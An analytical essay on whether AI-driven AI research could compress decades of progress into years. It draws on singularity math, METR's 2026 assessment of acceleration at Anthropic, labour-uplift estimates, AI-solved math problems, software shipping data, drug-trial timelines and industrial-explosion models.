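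Extra progress on one condition can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n, and each generation multiplies *A* by 2 to the power of *A*. Growth isn't singular because the generation times add up to infinity. In the second, generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and generation *n* adds only 1/n to *A*, but *A* still grows without limit in a finite time, so growth is singular.

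If *A* starts at 1 and the first step takes a year, *A* in the first example has 620 digits after just over two years. In the second, the singularity arrives after about a hundred years, and *A* barely grows for most of that time. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore helps very little in predicting how fast it will be in the next decade.

### When cycles stop getting shorter

Ord thinks the time needed for each round of improvement is very unlikely to approach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades to develop, while better training methods take months. An AI can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but these account for only a small part of its research ability, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change.

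If each step multiplies capability by the same factor, a minimum generation time would divide an intelligence explosion into four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | People do the research at human speed | Exponential |
| Acceleration | AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| Machine speed | AI does the work and the cycles reach their minimum length | Exponential, but much faster than before |
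| Saturation | Capability approaches a ceiling | Slows to a plateau |

Solomonoff's series shows how fast the machine-speed phase could be. If no doubling of computing speed can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After just under four years, computing speed is growing about 4,000-fold a year, though it never reaches a singularity.

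Even if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, a century of AI progress could still happen in a decade, because a constant tenfold speed-up would be enough. The minimum would prevent this only if it were too long, or if each generation brought too small an improvement. It depends on what AI can speed up, and nobody has measured it.

### Ceilings on capability

The machine-speed phase could also end too early to matter. Ord lists several limits that AI might reach. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict every chaotic system. The sun's energy would also cap how much computing AI could do until it spread beyond the solar system.

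Lower limits could stop the loop much earlier. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computing, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack much of what an AI needs to know, especially things that people rarely put into words. The first AI to start the loop could also have weaknesses that it can't overcome.

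A limit on one part of the work can hold back overall progress even when the other parts can still improve a lot. If training a model involved two essential processes that each used half of the computing power, and AI cut one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency would only double. Wu and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for progress that accelerates while AI improves the easy part, then stalls until AI can improve the hard part. They give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, which can improve only twofold if they already use half of a chip's capacity.

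They expect AI to help most with the parts whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster. Progress could therefore speed up early on, but only briefly.

### What a few months of data can show

Suppose AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. It would be easy to conclude that growth was heading for a singularity. Ord uses this example to show that it needn't be. If the growth rate continues to rise by ten percentage points a month, it is 0.1·t after *t* months. Adding up the growth over time gives

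A(t) = A₀·e^(0.05·t²)

*A* is then about six times its starting level after half a year, 1,300 times after one year and 3 trillion times after two. It grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at any given time.

Those three months also fit other futures. Growth might stay at 30% a month, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 23-fold a year. Or the monthly rate might rise quickly enough to make growth singular. Both the integral and the singularity theorem depend on the whole path to infinity, so faster growth later can offset slow growth at one stage. No measurement over a finite period can show whether growth would diverge without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

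This also limits what the estimates of *r* can show, since they describe only a finite range of software efficiency. Ord still treats a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against it. But near 1, small differences in *r* lead to completely different outcomes, and the margins of error are much larger than those differences.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Suppose a system's average time between mistakes grows without limit. Capability measured this way becomes infinite, but the system has only reached 100% reliability on one set of tasks. The task lengths that Tadepalli used to estimate capability growth could behave similarly. AI might complete benchmark tasks of any length and still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas.

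Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times were still getting shorter, further acceleration would be more plausible. If they had reached a minimum, growth couldn't become singular while that minimum held, though AI might already be improving very fast.

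## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

The most detailed outside study of one company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is responsible for most of the increase. If so, AI already contributes a good deal to its own improvement, although people still direct the work.

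### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff spent roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to use the models themselves.

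The unreleased models matter because a company can use a model in its own research long before customers get it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results for the released models alone. The newer internal models fit that explanation poorly, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

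These estimates use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
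| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in nearly two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR includes and on its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty, and its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration.

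METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

The benchmarks are becoming less useful as Anthropic's models get close to full marks on many of them. In METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

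Most of the METR team settled on an estimate of "about twice". They based it on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic didn't allow them to publish.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so something else must explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

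In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because coding up a single idea could take a day or two, and that AI now lets them try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

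Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. Estimates of the returns ratio depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, so the redactions cover some of the data most needed to judge whether the loop can sustain itself.

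METR also disclosed possible conflicts of interest of its own. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

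METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

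### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of human researchers, must be larger at Anthropic than the resulting speed-up in AI progress, because researchers supply only part of what progress needs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

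She starts from the two sources of growth in effective training compute, more training compute and better algorithms, whose growth rates add together. If each used to supply one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four while training compute still supplies one would require three from algorithms, three times as many as before. If training compute used to supply only a third of the total, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

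Cotra puts the likely value at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × (experiment compute)^½

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

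That would be enough to double progress at first, but faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring and cheaper computing were enough to offset the growing difficulty at the old pace, but sustaining the new pace requires a larger uplift from AI every month. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the uplift may have to be about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

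An uplift of 10 speeds up research more than having ten times as many staff, because people in a larger team duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji reactions. In October, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

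The calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. If training compute and algorithms contributed equally in the past and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would need an uplift of about 2.7 before diminishing returns, while a speed-up of 3 would need nearly 18. METR wouldn't rule out either speed-up, so the doubling is consistent with a wide range of uplifts.

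Cotra expects the effect to compound if it continues. Some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

### Reasons to expect a smaller uplift

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people have read too much into them.

Tadepalli's main objection is to Cotra's assumption that the computing power used for experiments stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to have them run more experiments.

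To see how much this matters, he uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In that model, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute were twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no change in the uplift. The table applies the formula to a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress, without accounting for diminishing returns.

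| Experiment compute relative to trend | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 1x | 5.3 |
| 2x | 3.0 |
| 2.5x | 2.5 |
| 5.6x | 1.3 |

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published six days later, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if computing for research has grown in proportion to the uplift.

AI could still be the cause if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, which is a fair description of the company's past year. But that weakens the evidence for the software loop, which has to work with a fixed stock of chips. Progress that depends on buying more chips could slow when growth in the chip supply does.

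Tadepalli also finds the reported uplifts hard to believe. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI models. The 98% figure corresponds to assuming that making researchers seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 (seven squared) times as many of them. The 91% figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. Tadepalli suspects that few of Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

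OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use current frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3. In the model, that would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

However, the survey measures only part of the uplift, because it compares current AI with an older model instead of with no AI. It also covers a different company. If the uplift at Anthropic is about 1.3, then according to the table, experiment compute would have to be more than five times its trend level to explain a doubling of progress. Either compute grew that much, or hiring and other factors contributed a lot, or the actual acceleration is well below 2.

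The question's wording may explain some of the gap between 1.3 and 12. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. If someone asked how much AI speeds up his work, he might be tempted to say five times, even though the review was a burst of one kind of work. He also suspects that people who say "12 times" would hesitate to say "1,100% more".

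Google DeepMind's recent success gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Six months earlier its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has since caught up with Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. If better internal AI were decisive, the companies that had it should have pulled further ahead. He concedes that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models. A company with enough talent and chips could also catch up for reasons unrelated to AI's help, so DeepMind's progress is stronger evidence against AI being the main determinant of progress today than against AI speeding up research.

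His last objection would hold even if METR's estimate were exactly right. It covers AI's contribution to AI research, and an AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could match the experts in them. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually expect the delay to come at that stage. METR's findings are a reason for them to expect automated AI research sooner, but not a shorter delay afterwards.

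### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published measurements of how they use AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. One measure of how much research AI performs is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

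How much that share speeds up research depends on which work AI takes over and whether it also helps people with the rest. If AI took over a random 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if AI took over mainly the easy parts, and larger if it also helped people with the remaining 74%, as it does at Anthropic.

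Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once did. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality.

An eightfold rise in code does show that the work has changed. Thomas Kwa of METR examined what such a rise implies if work other than coding is a bottleneck. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and needed the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that they now write more code for each unit of other work, perhaps to test ideas they would once have dropped. The extra lines are then probably worth less than the earlier ones.

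OpenAI's usage figures raise the same problem. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that the company's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Some of that work wasn't worth a researcher's day, so nobody would have done it by hand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the company's usage figures.

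The company also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published success rates two months later. Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents can therefore complete some tasks that take people days but still fail at more than half of those that take a few hours. The 46% also covers only delegated tasks, which researchers presumably chose because they thought the tasks suited an agent.

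A success rate of 46% can save less time than it seems to. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, writing instructions and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. The average task then takes

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. Second attempts would raise that figure, as would running several agents at once.

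In METR's May 2026 survey of AI users, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew of its earlier findings that people can misjudge how much AI affects their productivity.

Poor design can also weaken a survey's evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it accepted that the risk was very low but found that the staff survey behind that conclusion provided little evidence for it. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

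### Well-specified tasks and open-ended research

The figures so far are for people working with AI, which is much better at some parts of research than at others. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse than them at choosing goals. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard for an employee, which also suggests that doing the whole job is much harder than doing parts of it.

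These weaknesses are compatible with the acceleration that METR found, which mostly concerns well-specified tasks. METR bases its estimate on an index of benchmarks, whose tasks mostly have clear answers, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct solutions. The choice of a research question can't be checked against a correct answer, and it may take months to find out whether the question was worth asking. Anthropic's researchers also choose the question themselves, give Claude the implementation and interpret the result, so Claude can save them a lot of time without being able to do their job.

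How much time AI saves researchers depends on how much of their job they can hand over to it. In the table, AI speeds up part of a researcher's work tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Share of working time that AI speeds up tenfold | Labour uplift |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.2 |

The first row might explain why the Slack polls and OpenAI's survey differ. Someone who uses AI for a quarter of their job and does that quarter ten times faster could honestly report a tenfold speed-up, yet value the AI as if it made the whole job only 1.3 times faster.

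An uplift of about 10 (the last row) would require AI to speed up almost everything researchers do, including most of their thinking about what to try next. That is hard to reconcile with the large gaps in judgement that Anthropic reports.

A researcher who can test an idea in an hour can get around this difficulty by relying less on judgement about which ideas are good and more on trial and error. The researcher who told METR about trying far more ideas was describing something like this. But every extra trial uses computing power, so if trial and error explains much of Anthropic's progress, computing power for experiments probably does too, as Tadepalli argues.

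## From faster AI research to faster progress in everything else

If better AI speeds up other fields, it should speed up mathematics first, because trial and error there needs few resources and no laboratory. Rapid progress in mathematics wouldn't guarantee the same elsewhere, since medical researchers have to wait for results from patients, and companies for construction.

### Mathematics in 2026

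To measure how fast mathematics has been moving, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

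That is at least 68 times the earlier average rate, and 16 times the rate of the best earlier year. By this measure, mathematics sped up well over tenfold, at least for half a year.

Ranking problems by mentions favours old questions in busy fields, and it measures attention more than importance. The count also doesn't show whether the pace has changed lastingly or a backlog is being cleared. These problems had accumulated over decades, and a system with new abilities might quickly solve the ones within its reach and then get stuck on the rest. At most 68 of the 100 are still open, so the recent pace could last only about another year in any case.

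The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worries that people are now using up good open problems like a nonrenewable resource. Anyone can write down endless open problems, such as finding some remote digit of pi, but few of them teach mathematicians anything.

Open mathematical problems have become cheap to attempt. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A computer has checked complete proofs for 42% of them. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired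 14 others, which *On mass-produced math* describes as normal for research at this level.

None of this has had an obvious effect on technology so far. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits signals into frequencies, but the gain is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He does expect practical uses once people understand the new ideas. That could take years, unless AI also applies the ideas.

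### Proofs and questions

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects a similar surge in AI research. He thinks AI solves open problems through great persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that this is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, and a solved conjecture matters to them mainly for the theories it inspires. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and care much less about why a method works.

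Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew its main ingredient, a technique called attention, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that tried many combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner.

The example benefits from hindsight, since it starts from a combination that worked. Someone searching in 2015 would also have had to try many that didn't, and each would have needed a training run.

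Patel also takes on an argument that Toby Ord made in August, before OpenAI's large release. Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* describes mathematics as a hierarchy of activities in which machines have so far taken over the lower levels. Computers automated numerical calculation, which once took up about half of eminent mathematicians' working lives, and later the manipulation of symbols. AI is now automating proof. Ord places asking the right questions and inventing new fields above proof.

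He argues that skill at proof can't replace skill at asking questions. The possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but couldn't identify the ones that mattered, would still be proving trivial ones when the last stars burned out.

Ord also measures how much information a question contributes. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the statement it asks about, except the one-bit answer. If a theorem takes 100 bits to write down, the question supplies 99 of them. But the amount of information missing doesn't show how hard it is to find. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and it wasn't settled until 2026.

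Ord's argument about new fields matters more for a decade of rapid progress. He thinks that mathematicians prove most of a field's deep but approachable theorems within its first few decades, after which returns diminish. New fields, such as probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces, then supply new questions. Their basic ideas were often simple enough to explain to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody had them for two thousand years. If AI can prove theorems but can't start new fields, mathematics could slow down again once the existing questions run out. Ord says there is very little evidence that AI can or can't start new fields, and that it might quickly learn to.

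Patel answers that AI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, without being able to ask powerful questions. He concedes that AI's successes tend to be in tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. One counterexample disproves a general claim, so a machine can sometimes succeed just by searching through cases, whereas a proof has to cover all of them.

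The data suggest that he conceded too much and that AI does more than search for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's release at 78 out of 372, or 21%.

Neither count tests Ord's claim, because both cover problems that people had already posed. But fields such as medicine and materials science also have many well-known unanswered questions. AI could make a lot of progress on those before its ability to pose new ones became the main constraint. Unlike in mathematics, though, it can't settle most of these questions just by thinking.

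### From more code to more software

Software development also needs no laboratory, but its results have to work for other people. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies what happens between writing code and getting it to users, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, which keeps people who were quietly using AI out of the comparison group.

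The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on an assigned task alone.

| Tools adopted | Increase in code changes saved ("commits") | Increase in software releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | about 40% | 10% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | about 140% | about 30% |
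| All three | about 180% | not estimated |

The study's headline figures are 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, but these cover different sets of tools. Eastwood explains in the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, the fair comparison is between 140% more coding activity and 30% more releases, which is still a large gap. The gap is larger when measured in lines of code. Interactive agents alone raised the number of lines by 741% and releases by 20%.

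People still had to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when a product was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so extra code does very little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. In the two-input version of the weak-links formula, that value would limit the total gain to about 26%, however much code AI wrote.

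New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI may be helping more.

These results are for AI that writes code well while people still handle the later stages. AGI could by definition also review, test and release software, which would remove the delays at those stages. But customers would have no more time to use the software, so a tenfold increase in software might still bring much less than a tenfold benefit.

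### How long a drug has to wait

One of the best-known forecasts of compressed progress is about medicine, the field with the longest unavoidable waits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He accepted that cells, animals and patients respond at their own pace, but he thought a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

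A current trial shows how long approval can take after AI has helped to find a drug. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) began dosing patients in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, which it developed with generative AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

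The Phase III trial of Rentosertib, a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese market report. Doctors will measure how much air each patient can forcibly breathe out, and how fast that amount declines over 52 weeks. More intelligent researchers could not shorten that period. Finding patients, analysing the results and getting approval take up the other two to three years. AI could shorten some of that, for example by matching patients to trials or preparing documents, but regulators and hospitals would also have to change how they work.

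Consider a drug programme that takes ten years, with three years of thinking and seven of waiting. Thinking includes choosing a target in the body, designing a molecule and interpreting results. Waiting includes animal tests, recruitment, treatment and official review. The split is only an illustration, since it varies a lot between drugs. If AI speeds up the thinking by a factor *s* and the waiting takes *w* years, then

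length of programme = 3/s + w

The last column of the table assumes that the world also starts ten times as many programmes from the first day.

| Thinking | Waiting | One programme | Time to get a century's worth of new drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| as now | 7 years | 10 years | 19 years |
| 10x faster | 7 years | 7.3 years | 16.3 years |
| instant | 7 years | 7 years | 16 years |
| 10x faster | 3.5 years | 3.8 years | 12.8 years |
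| 10x faster | 1 year | 1.3 years | 10.3 years |

Even if thinking took no time, a single drug programme would be only 1.4 times as fast. Running more programmes at once makes a much larger difference. Programmes already under way would supply ten years' worth of drugs over the first decade. If ten times as many started each year from now on, the new ones would begin to finish after that decade and supply ten years' worth every year, so the remaining 90 years' worth would take nine more years. A century's worth of drugs could therefore arrive within two decades even if each trial took as long as it does now.

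Fitting a century of new drugs into a decade would take about ten times as many trial patients a year, unless fewer drugs failed. Finding that many would be hard for a rare disease. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials now succeeds, and AI raised that to one in two, the same number of patients would yield five times as many approved drugs. Amodei argued that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A drug that works much better shows its effect in a smaller or shorter trial. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines within about a year, when the benefit was large and governments were in a hurry. Trials would still need many patients to find rare side effects, and years to find those that develop slowly.

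Counting drugs also overstates progress if each generation of medicine depends on what doctors learned from the last. Only two 7.3-year programmes fit one after another into 16 years, compared with ten ten-year programmes in a century. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on either much shorter trials or another way to learn how drugs affect patients, such as simulations. Nobody has shown that simulations can predict a drug's effects in the body well enough to replace trials.

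Waiting takes up a smaller share of research time in other fields. If it took up only a tenth of a project, as it might when chemists test small samples of battery materials, then thinking ten times as fast would finish the project about five times as fast. Putting a new battery into millions of cars would take longer, because it requires building factories.

### Factories that build factories

Machines could also build factories much faster than people can. In an "industrial explosion", AI-directed robots and factories make more robots and factories, so the workforce grows along with the factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, describes three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things with atomic precision.

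Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the speed of each phase in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They thought human workers directed by AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Autonomous factories using current physical technology could then double about once a year, and atomically precise machines might eventually double in days or weeks. To get the yearly figure, they estimated how long the world's existing machines and buildings would take to reproduce their own value if they were used only to mine materials and make more machines and buildings.

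Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from much more detailed data. In Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and buildings that each one holds. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. With only one industry, the calculation becomes

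g = s · v

where *g* is the growth rate, *s* is the share of net output that the economy reinvests, and *v* is the net output that a dollar of capital yields each year after paying for wear. If *v* is 0.83 and the economy reinvests everything, it doubles in ten months. If it reinvests half, it doubles in 20 months.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested half its output, it would double in 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would also make little sense without workers to run them.

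Even expensive robots could pay for themselves within months. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would do so in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot, about the price of the best humanoid robots in 2025, and get a little under six months. Both estimates assume that a robot's work stays as valuable as a person's is now. As robots spread, the price of that work would fall, so payback would take longer even though robots would also get cheaper.

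The first years would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary robots and automated factories exist. In Binder's model of the transition, the economy takes several years to double its production. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. If a third doubling took one year, generation would reach eight times its starting level about seven years after AGI, slightly more than it would in a century of growth at 2% a year. If every doubling took twice as long, the eightfold increase would take about 14 years.

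This is a century of growth in quantity, not of technological progress. Binder assumes no new technology, so his economy makes far more of what people could already make in 2017. That growth could still speed up research by supplying more laboratories, equipment and power. New technology would in turn be necessary for doubling times much below a year.

The case for weekly doubling rests partly on examples from biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and that one species of bacterium doubles in under ten minutes. This shows that physics allows very fast reproduction, but duckweed only produces more duckweed. A factory that could reproduce that fast and also make solar panels or computer chips would need technology that nobody yet knows how to build, so the third phase is much more speculative than the second.

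### What could hold the factories back

Critics object that robots would still need land, energy and minerals to build factories. If robots made labour plentiful, these inputs would become scarcer by comparison, and their prices would rise until they limited growth. Binder replies that mining accounts for only about 1% of output. If mining costs rose tenfold, total costs would rise by about 9%, which would slow growth without stopping it. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

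His reply addresses the average cost of materials better than it addresses particular shortages. New mines and power lines need land and permits, and a shortage of one essential mineral could hold up production until engineers found a substitute. Several such delays of a few years each would matter a great deal to a forecast of yearly doubling, but less to one that allows two decades.

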